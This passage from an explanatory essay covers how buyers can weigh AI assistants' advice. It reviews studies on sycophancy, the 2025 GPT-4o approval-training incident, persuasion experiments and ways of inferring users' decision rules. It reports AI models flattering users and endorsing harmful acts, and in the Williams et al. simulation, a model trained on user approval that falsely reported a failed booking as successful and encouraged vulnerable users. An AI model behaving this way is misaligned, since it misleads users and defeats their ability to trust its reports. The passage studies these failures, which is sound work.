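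Sources that look separate can depend on each other in a similar way. Five websites may have published text from the same model, and five assistants may have learned from the same web pages. The models that Malthouse and colleagues tested, from three companies, all listed the same five drill brands. The three models in Chu and Hou's experiments, also from different companies, all favoured the real brand over its invented equivalents for skincare, USB cables and batteries. A buyer who asks all three assistants about such products gets the same answer three times and learns no more than by asking one.

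The models differed much more when they had other information. When an invented brand had a slightly higher rating than the real one, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of comparisons and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%, but Claude Sonnet in only 22%. When invented customer testimonials replaced the better rating, the figures were 69%, 81% and 7%. The models in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also differed in how they rated arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

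None of these studies measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with a known answer. Without that rate, the buyer can't tell how much weight to give agreement between assistants, so she should treat it as weak evidence. Disagreement is more useful because it shows her that at least one assistant is wrong about which machine will last longer, and that she needs to check.

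Her own message can also make the answers depend on each other. If she tells five assistants that she is leaning towards the quieter machine, all five may tilt their answers towards it. To get independent opinions, she should leave her preference out.

An assistant can make the majority cue more reliable by tracing where the opinions come from. If four of five reviews rest on the same laboratory test, it can tell the user that there are only two sources. Ten thousand owners who each report on their own machine are much closer to independent, and if most of them are satisfied, she has good reason to follow them.

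### How much a "yes" is worth

Suppose that the buyer has chosen a machine and is 60% sure that it is the better one. She asks an adviser, who agrees. How much surer she should become depends on how often the adviser would also have agreed if she had been wrong. Take a candid adviser who agrees with 90% of the people who are right and 30% of those who are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right is now

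0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

A more agreeable adviser also agrees with 90% of the people who are right, but with 80% of those who are wrong.

| Adviser | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her confidence after a "yes" | Her confidence after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 90% | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The agreeable adviser's "yes" should raise her confidence by only three points, to 63%. If she mistakes this adviser for the candid one, she will be 82% sure. If she then rephrases the question twice, gets two more yeses and counts each as fresh evidence from a candid adviser, she will reach 98%.

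People are prone to this mistake because they tend to look for confirmation. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12. Each "yes" made them surer, but the rule was only that the numbers increase. To discover this, they had to try a set that their own guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 10. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a similar task with feedback from a chatbot. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann cite this second experiment as evidence that using AI may strengthen the tendency to look for confirmation.

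### How often assistants agree

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all the writers to be at fault, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of actions that were harmful, deceptive or illegal, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

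The forum's verdict isn't always fair, but it gives a rough idea of how often models agree with people who are wrong. The test included only people judged to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often models agree with people who are right. Assuming such a model also agreed with 90% of the people who were right, its agreement would raise a user's confidence from 60% to 73%, about halfway between the results for the two advisers in the table.

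Newer models still agree too readily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in its default form and again with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement.

| Measure | No instruction | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer that matched the user's stated view on questions about language technology (50% would be neutral) | 72% | 55% |
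| Accepted the user's assumptions about a personal situation without question | 50% | 20% |
| Found the writer not at fault in both of two opposing accounts of the same quarrel | 25% | 19% |
| Had the right answer after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one | 60% | 82% |

Accuracy on neutral exam questions was 54% without the instruction and 53% with it, so the model had the same knowledge in both cases and differed mainly in how readily it went along with the user. A developer can therefore change the validity of an assistant's agreement as a cue by adding a paragraph of instructions that the user never sees. The last row also shows that an assistant may give in after an argument even when its first answer was right, so users shouldn't take this as confirmation that they were right.

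### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how sycophantic replies affect the people who read them. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. Of the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% from the disapproving condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% from the affirming one.

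There was no comparison group with a neutral chatbot or without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval. Nobody knows who was at fault in the remembered conflicts, and an honest adviser would have agreed with some participants. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, however, outside judges had found the person in the wrong, and the effects were larger.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views on topics such as gun control more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they took agreement as a sign of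 fairness. One-sided facts caused the change in views, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Leaving out facts that count against the user's view may therefore do more harm than a polite tone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from ones set up to agree or disagree. In their own experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

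The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move participants further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but they did not end up further apart than those who decided alone.

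Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a simple model in which users know roughly how much an assistant flatters and discount its support accordingly. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a less optimistic model, in which even a perfectly rational user can become convinced of a false idea because the assistant endorses each bolder version of it. The experiment is better evidence about short conversations, but it can't rule out this happening over weeks of use.

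The results may differ partly because the assistants had different information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the assistant could supply facts and arguments that the participant had missed, and these were useful even when the selection was slanted. People's choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. In a quarrel, the assistant has only the user's side, so its agreement mostly repeats what she has told it. The comparison matters too. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable assistant with no assistant.

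Developers might worry that users would leave a more candid assistant. Cheng's participants were 13% more willing to return to the affirming chatbot than to the disapproving one. When Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day week with a chatbot, participants rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary one. But they did not rate deliberately sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Users seem to dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but they don't want ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy.

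Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the model's wording. If it was the wording, developers could make a candid assistant more popular without making it less candid.

### Following a user's rule without endorsing her answer

Suppose the buyer writes, "I always go by the brand, so I'm leaning towards machine A. Good choice?" A sycophantic assistant says yes, while one that adapts to her rule applies it to the correct facts, even if that means disagreeing with her choice. If another company has bought A's brand and now makes the machines more cheaply, while B's maker has kept its good record, her rule favours B, and the assistant should tell her so.

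A designer can test for the difference by changing one thing in the conversation at a time. If only the buyer's stated leaning changes, from A to B, the recommendation should stay the same. If the facts about the brands change, the recommendation should change when her rule requires it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their models pairs of messages that differed only in the user's leaning, and designers could check any new version of an assistant the same way.

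The test doesn't suit questions of taste. If the buyer asks which of two colours she would enjoy more, her leaning is the best evidence, and the answer should follow it. A high rate of agreement is also not in itself a fault. If 60% of the people who ask have chosen well, the candid adviser in the earlier example agrees with 66% of them overall and the agreeable one with 86%. The two advisers differ only in how they respond to people who have chosen badly, so developers need to measure agreement separately for users who are right and users who are wrong.

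The assistant's software could also remove the buyer's preference from her message, have the model compare the two machines, and only then check the result against her preference. If they match, the assistant can tell her that it reached the same choice without knowing hers.

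## When the assistant adapts to the user and persuades

Removing the buyer's preference from her message stops it from influencing one answer. Over the next year, though, she will ask the assistant about hundreds of other things, and she will learn from the results how far to trust it. Its developer may also use her reactions to change the assistant.

The simple rules in the earlier sections all depend on an environment that is stable enough for a person to learn which cues work and that doesn't change in response to the rule. A dishwasher's pump wears out at the same rate whether the owner chose the machine by brand or by repair record. Sellers do respond to buyers' rules, for example by putting a respected old name on a cheap machine, but this usually takes years and affects every buyer alike. By contrast, a developer can update an assistant overnight, and an assistant that remembers earlier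 conversations can adjust to one person.

### Learning from good and bad feedback

In the early twentieth century, a doctor in New York was famous for predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He was always right, because his hands carried typhoid from one patient to the next. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses his case to show how experience can mislead. It calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives people plenty of accurate feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

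Their test is to compare the setting in which a person learns a rule with the setting in which she applies it. They give the example of a manager who hires people by their scores on a test. The same mismatches can arise with an assistant:

| Mismatch | The manager | The assistant's user |
|---|---|---|
| Some results are missing | Never sees how the rejected candidates would have worked | Never sees how long the other dishwasher would have lasted |
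| The cases have changed | Doesn't know that the best candidates no longer apply | Doesn't know that an update has changed how often "I'm sure" is right |
| The rule affects the results | Gives the people he hires excellent mentors, so they do well | Hears that a friend is angry with her, writes a cold message, and gets an angry reply |

Change alone doesn't make an environment wicked, because people can learn a regular pattern such as the seasons. An assistant also isn't a wicked environment for every purpose. A programmer who runs the code it writes soon sees whether it works, and someone who follows its instructions for descaling a kettle can tell within an hour whether they worked.

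The danger is that people tend to assume the two settings match. After fifty good answers about kettles and recipes, the buyer may conclude that the assistant's "I'm sure" is reliable and believe it about how a dishwasher will hold up in its ninth year. Her experience comes from easy questions with quick feedback, but the dishwasher question is hard, and models are more often overconfident on hard questions.

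### What training on approval teaches a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model after it has learned to write from examples:

1. The training software gives the model a prompt, and the model writes several answers.
2. The software scores the answers on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
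3. It adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Repeated training on user ratings can optimize a model for the cues in users' heuristics. Suppose users press "thumbs up" more often when an answer sounds sure or agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Training then makes sure-sounding, agreeable answers more common, including among the wrong ones, so these features become less and less reliable signs that an answer is right. This can happen without the model intending to please anyone.

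How far this goes depends on the weight of each signal. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while an agreeable one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.74. If it makes up 50%, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. The two answers tie at 40%, so a developer who gradually raises the weight of approval may notice no change until then.

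Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

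Short-term feedback is a wicked learning environment for the developer too, because a buyer rates the assistant's answer about a dishwasher years before the machine breaks down.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took such training further in a simulation. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on the approval of users played by other models. In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

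In another task, simulated users confided harmful wishes, such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice. It could easily pick them out because the researchers' background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such notes, though an assistant with a long memory may have similar information. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the change.

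### A framework for gradual drift

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a user and an assistant adapt to each other for months. Several of them work at the Max Planck institute where Gigerenzer's group developed its theory. Like that group, they think people can learn which heuristics work while their environment is stable, and they expect AI to make it less stable.

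In their account, a user's beliefs shape her questions. She leaves some of the comparing and checking to the assistant, which fits its answers to the preferences she has stated or it has inferred. Each answer then influences her next question. They call this mutual influence entanglement. The dishwasher buyer might ask why brand A is so reliable, then which of A's models is quietest, then where to buy it. Brand B drops out of the conversation, and she becomes more confident in A without learning anything new about how long either machine lasts.

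The expected result is drift, a gradual and often unnoticed move away from what the person would otherwise have thought or done. Cognitive drift affects what she believes, how sure she is and how much evidence she thinks she needs. In behavioural drift, she acts differently, such as by checking fewer answers or acting on them sooner. Drift may also reach people who never use an assistant, for instance when one family member repeats the assistant's claims at dinner and the others get used to not checking them.

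The framework identifies four points at which someone could interrupt this process:

- before a conversation, when the user decides what role to give the assistant
- during it, when an answer makes her feel sure
- over days or weeks, when she keeps returning to the same question
- just before she acts on what she has read

The remedies proposed for these points are mostly boosts, such as a habit of asking for the strongest counterargument.

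Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present all this as conjectures and a research plan, not as findings. They mention news reports of a lawyer who cited invented cases in court and of a person who spent weeks in a delusional conversation with a chatbot about a new mathematical theory. These reports show that such things can happen, but they don't show how often. They also stress that drift isn't always harmful, since learning is a gradual change too, and that it could occur even if every answer were accurate.

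This breadth makes the framework hard to refute. If drift can be good or bad, and users may not notice it, nearly any change over a few months will fit it. Gigerenzer made a similar complaint about representativeness. To test the framework properly, researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant that adapts to them or one that doesn't, and predict beforehand how the two groups will differ in their beliefs and in how they check the assistant's answers.

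### Experiments on feedback loops

None of the published experiments the framework draws on tests this whole process, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of it in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, and people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then used these answers to train an image-recognition network, whose output was "sad" 65% of the time.

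A new group then judged more faces, saw the network's answer each time, and could change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "sad" 50% of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same face, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. The increase didn't occur when other people took the network's place.

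The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. It reproduced a three-point tilt towards "sad" when the training answers were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random, because the tilt was then the only pattern in the data.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they practised with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own overestimate grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

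These results support one half of the framework, that people can absorb a machine's bias without realising how much. They also show that an accurate machine makes people more accurate. But the machines did not adapt to the participants or chat with them, and people may be easier to sway about faces they saw for half a second than about their own opinions.

The other half, adaptation to the user, has weaker support. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models used the person's earlier conversations or survey answers. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. Five days is a short time to observe drift, but the result is a reason not to assume that personalisation causes it.

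### What makes a model persuasive

Sycophancy mostly moves people further in the direction they already favour. A model can also be used to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked about it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

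Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.4 points to the effect. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added an estimated 1.6. Three other changes did more, and each made the models' factual claims less accurate:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |
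| Picking the reply, from at least 12, that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | 2.3 | Share fell by 2 points |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | Share fell by 13 points |

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, they made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a developer who rewards a model only for being persuasive may also get more false claims.

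*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models with people, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, helped choose the topics, and had paid time to prepare. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

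| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points, compared with a chat on another subject) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI was also better at getting people to act. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

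The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, whether or not the claims were accurate. Whether listeners felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

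One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer is that people judge the strength of a case by the number of arguments for it. That resembles tallying, which can work well when a person counts the cues on both sides. But if an assistant trying to sell machine A lists twenty facts in its favour and none for machine B, A wins the tally even if B is the better machine.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

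### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what a biased assistant does in everyday use. They built a chat platform, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing, when a related subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

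The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point when answers were counted as votes on paying everyone $1,500 a month, a change that could be due to chance. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. It was no larger among people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings, and weekly surveys showed no sign of it building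 up.

Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, though they trusted the two about equally.

This is the best evidence against the idea that an assistant can easily shift people's beliefs without their noticing. The drift framework, however, describes an assistant that mostly goes along with what the user already thinks, and this chatbot argued against the user's view, so the result doesn't refute that framework. It also doesn't cover users who raise the subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. One such discussion moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

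The dishwasher buyer's case is closer to the side experiment. She has asked which machine to buy, so an assistant with a hidden preference for one manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a chance to recommend it. An auditor could still detect this preference, as with advertisers' influence, because it has to appear in the answers to have any effect.

### Persuading people of the truth

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted at a follow-up two months later. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in machines. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.45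 standard deviations over nine trials, which is larger than the effect of open conversation about basic income in Velez and colleagues' own study.

An assistant that never challenged a user's beliefs would give up this benefit. It could leave a patient relying on a rumour about a vaccine when a few specific facts might have changed her mind. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also led by Costello, in which language models effectively persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

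### What this means for correcting users

Now that assistants are so persuasive, it is harder for a developer to argue that an unneeded correction does little harm because the user will weigh it and decide for herself. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

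Suppose that 100 users each disagree with an assistant about which of two machines will last longer, and that they cannot tell its good arguments from its bad ones. The net number it helps is the number it moves to the right answer minus the number it moves to the wrong one:

| | It changes 10% of minds | It changes 50% of minds |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is right in 80 cases | 8 − 2 = 6 helped | 40 − 10 = 30 helped |
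| The assistant is right in 40 cases | 4 − 6 = 2 harmed | 20 − 30 = 10 harmed |

Being more persuasive multiplies both the benefit of good corrections and the harm of bad ones by five here, but it doesn't make the assistant right more often. The case for correcting users therefore depends on how often the assistant is right when it disagrees with them, which may be much less often than it is right overall. A user's willingness to change her mind is not evidence that the correction was sound.

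An assistant's persuasive power also affects how it should correct someone. If the buyer's chosen machine is under recall, the assistant can say so and link to the notice, which she can check in a minute. Ten more arguments would make her more likely to agree, but they would have the same effect if there were no recall. Being brief also loses less persuasiveness than a developer might fear, since even at about 55 words per message the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

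## Identifying a user's rule and fitting answers to it

The dishwasher buyer told the assistant that her rule is to go by brand. Most users only ask for a recommendation, so the assistant has to work out their rule before it can adapt to it or correct it.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

The question of how long a dishwasher will last has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. When the same buyer looks for a flat to rent, there is no right answer in this sense, because the best flat depends partly on her tastes, and her rule partly expresses them. If she refuses to look at flats without a balcony, it makes no sense to ask about the balcony's cue validity, because she wants the balcony itself and isn't using it to infer something else.

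Most choices mix fact and taste. A renter may want a quiet street as a matter of taste, but if she judges quietness from photographs, she is making an inference that could be wrong. An assistant can correct her facts and let her decide how much each one matters. A rule of taste can still serve her badly by her own standards, for instance if a rent limit of £1,100 excludes a £1,105 flat she would have loved.

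### Three rules for one table of flats

Suppose the assistant lists four flats in this order:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 40 minutes | No |
| B | £900 | 55 minutes | Yes |
| C | £1,150 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| D | £1,050 | 30 minutes | Yes |

If she is satisficing, like Simon's house seller, and her limits are £1,100 and 45 minutes, she takes A and never reads about the other three.

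She could instead use what researchers call a lexicographic rule, comparing all the flats on the attribute she cares about most and looking at others only to break a tie. This rule is the counterpart of take-the-best for matters of taste. She chooses B if rent matters most to her and C if the commute does.

Elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, removes options one requirement at a time until one remains. For example, a user choosing among four flats drops any more than 45 minutes away (B), then any over £1,100 (C), then any without a balcony (A), and is left with D.

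Someone who likes low rent, short journeys and balconies could therefore choose any of the four flats, depending on her rule. The order in which the assistant lists the flats affects only the satisficer, who would have taken D if it had come first. The order in which she checks the requirements can change the result of elimination. If someone else rents D, each remaining flat fails exactly one requirement, and elimination leaves the flat that fails the requirement she would have checked last. Checking commute and then rent leaves A, rent and then balcony leaves B, and balcony and then commute leaves C.

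An assistant that knows a user's rule can fit its answer to that rule. It can ask a satisficer for her standards and list the flats that meet them with the most promising first, so that she benefits from a search she didn't have to do. For someone who chooses by rent, it can add the heating bill to each rent and mention that £100 more would save her 15 minutes each way. It can tell someone who rules out flats over a set limit that flat C is only £50 over, in case she picked a round number rather than her actual limit.

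### Inferring the rule from choices

Say the assistant suspects that she goes either by rent or by commute, and considers the two equally likely. It also assumes that she slips 10% of the time, choosing the flat that her rule would reject. It then shows her two flats, one cheaper and one closer to work, and she picks the cheaper one. She would do this with a probability of 0.9 if she goes by rent and 0.1 if she goes by commute. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

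new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.1

| Her choices | Odds that she goes by rent |
|---|---|
| The cheaper flat, once | 9 to 1 |
| The cheaper flat, four times out of four | 6,561 to 1 |
| The cheaper flat three times and the closer one once | 81 to 1 |
| A flat that is both cheaper and closer, any number of times | 1 to 1 |

In the last row both rules recommend the same flat, so the ratio is 0.9/0.9 and the odds don't change. An assistant could watch a hundred such choices and learn nothing about her rule, while four well-chosen pairs would be almost enough to identify it.

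The odds of 6,561 to 1 are less certain than they look. If she slips 30% of the time, four choices give odds of only about 30 to 1. A more serious problem is that her real rule may not be among the candidates. If she takes whichever flat comes first, and the assistant always lists the cheaper one first, the calculation will strongly favour a rule she has never used. The assistant can guard against this by varying the order.

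The information a person looks up is further evidence of their rule. In the experiments in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, participants choose between gambles whose pay-offs are hidden until they click on them, and the sequence of clicks shows their strategy. A user's questions in a chat can provide the same kind of evidence. Someone who asks for the rent of every flat and then decides is probably choosing by rent. But if the assistant volunteers the rent, commute, balcony and floor plan of every flat, the user has no need to ask, and the assistant loses this evidence.

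The assistant can also ask the user how she is deciding. *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003) reports an experiment in which 12 people chose between shares and afterwards picked the statement that best described their strategy. Ten picked a description that fitted what they had done. The sample was tiny, and the participants had just made 120 similar choices, but asking takes the assistant only one line.

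### How many people decide on one reason

The starting odds don't have to be even, because laboratory studies give some idea of how common one-reason decisions are. In the usual task, a participant predicts which of two invented companies will have the more profitable shares, and can pay to reveal facts such as whether each company has financial reserves. Someone using take-the-best stops buying facts after finding the first one on which the companies differ.

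Newell and Shanks report that Arndt Bröder classified about 65% of participants as using take-the-best when facts were expensive, but only about 15% when they were cheap or free. Bröder had made people buy the facts in order of validity, which favours the rule. Newell and Shanks let their participants buy facts in any order. In their first experiment, six of the eight participants facing a high relative cost seldom bought more facts than they needed, compared with one of the eight facing a low relative cost. But only one of the 16 followed take-the-best in full, partly because most had not learned which facts were the most useful. In the next experiment, Newell and Shanks told the 12 participants the right order and classified about half as using the rule, though only four stopped at the first deciding fact in more than 80% of trials. Those who used the rule earned an average of £4.60, compared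 with £3.56 for the others.

People also tend to adopt rules that earn them more. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews 11 experimental conditions in which the task was new to participants. The share who used take-the-best rose with its expected earnings (a correlation of 0.83), but the adjustment was far from complete. In one experiment, 38% of participants kept paying for a worthless fact. When the pay-offs changed after 80 rounds, most people kept to the rule they were used to, and a hint about the change hardly helped. A user's past choices may therefore reflect a habit that no longer suits her.

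When all the facts were on the screen, Bröder's participants were less likely to simplify if they were also busy with a second task. Take-the-best paid slightly better, and 60% used it under normal conditions, but only 26% did while also counting how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits. Bröder and Newell conclude that weighing several visible facts takes little effort and that working out which rule to use is the hard part. When people had to recall the facts from memory, a second task made take-the-best more common. Bröder and Gaissmaier, in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, found matching evidence in response times, which grew with the number of facts a person would have to retrieve before reaching one that decided the question.

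Users can see facts in a chat with almost no effort, so the share who rely on one reason is probably closer to Bröder's 15% than to his 65%. At 15%, the odds that a user relies on one reason are about 1 to 6, and a single choice that suggests this raises them only to about 1.6 to 1. A personality profile is unlikely to help, because none of the 15 plausible traits Bröder tested explained who preferred which strategy.

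The studies also leave open whether people have separate rules. Someone who sometimes stops after one fact and sometimes after four may always follow the same procedure, gathering evidence until she has enough, but vary how much she considers enough. Bröder and Newell acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two accounts. A designer often doesn't need to know which is right, because under either account she mainly needs to know how much the user wants to hear before deciding.

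### Predicting a choice without knowing the rule

A language model might predict a user's choice directly, without first identifying the user's rule. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people work through six classic choice problems with a chatbot. Three tested framing, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example when a restaurant's distance is given in miles or in minutes. The other three tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option the problem presents as the current one. Before each problem, the chatbot asked either simple yes-or-no questions or demanding ones. In one demanding example, a fourth musician gave as many shows as the second for the same pay as the third.

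Both biases appeared, and the demanding conversation made some of the effects stronger. The researchers then gave language models each person's demographic details, with or without the preceding conversation, and had them predict that person's choice. In several of the problems, predictions were significantly more accurate when the models had the conversation. The older GPT-4 family predicted people's choices better than the GPT-5 family did.

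Correctly predicting a user's choice doesn't reveal the rule behind it. A user who is predicted to keep her current electricity tariff may prefer it, or she may be too tired to compare alternatives. If she prefers it, the assistant should leave her alone, but if she is tired, it could offer a short comparison. The experiment also shows that the conversation itself can produce the bias. A long, confusing exchange may push her towards the default, and an assistant that then records a preference for the default has partly measured its own effect on her.

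### How people decide in conversation

The laboratory tasks involve clicking on boxes, but Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversation in *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations for Conversational AI*. They took 955 written conversations, 15,476 utterances in all, from a public Korean dataset in which people were deciding about food or travel. They had GPT-4 label the data after refining its instructions until its labels showed no major disagreement with those of human coders on three consecutive batches of 20 conversations.

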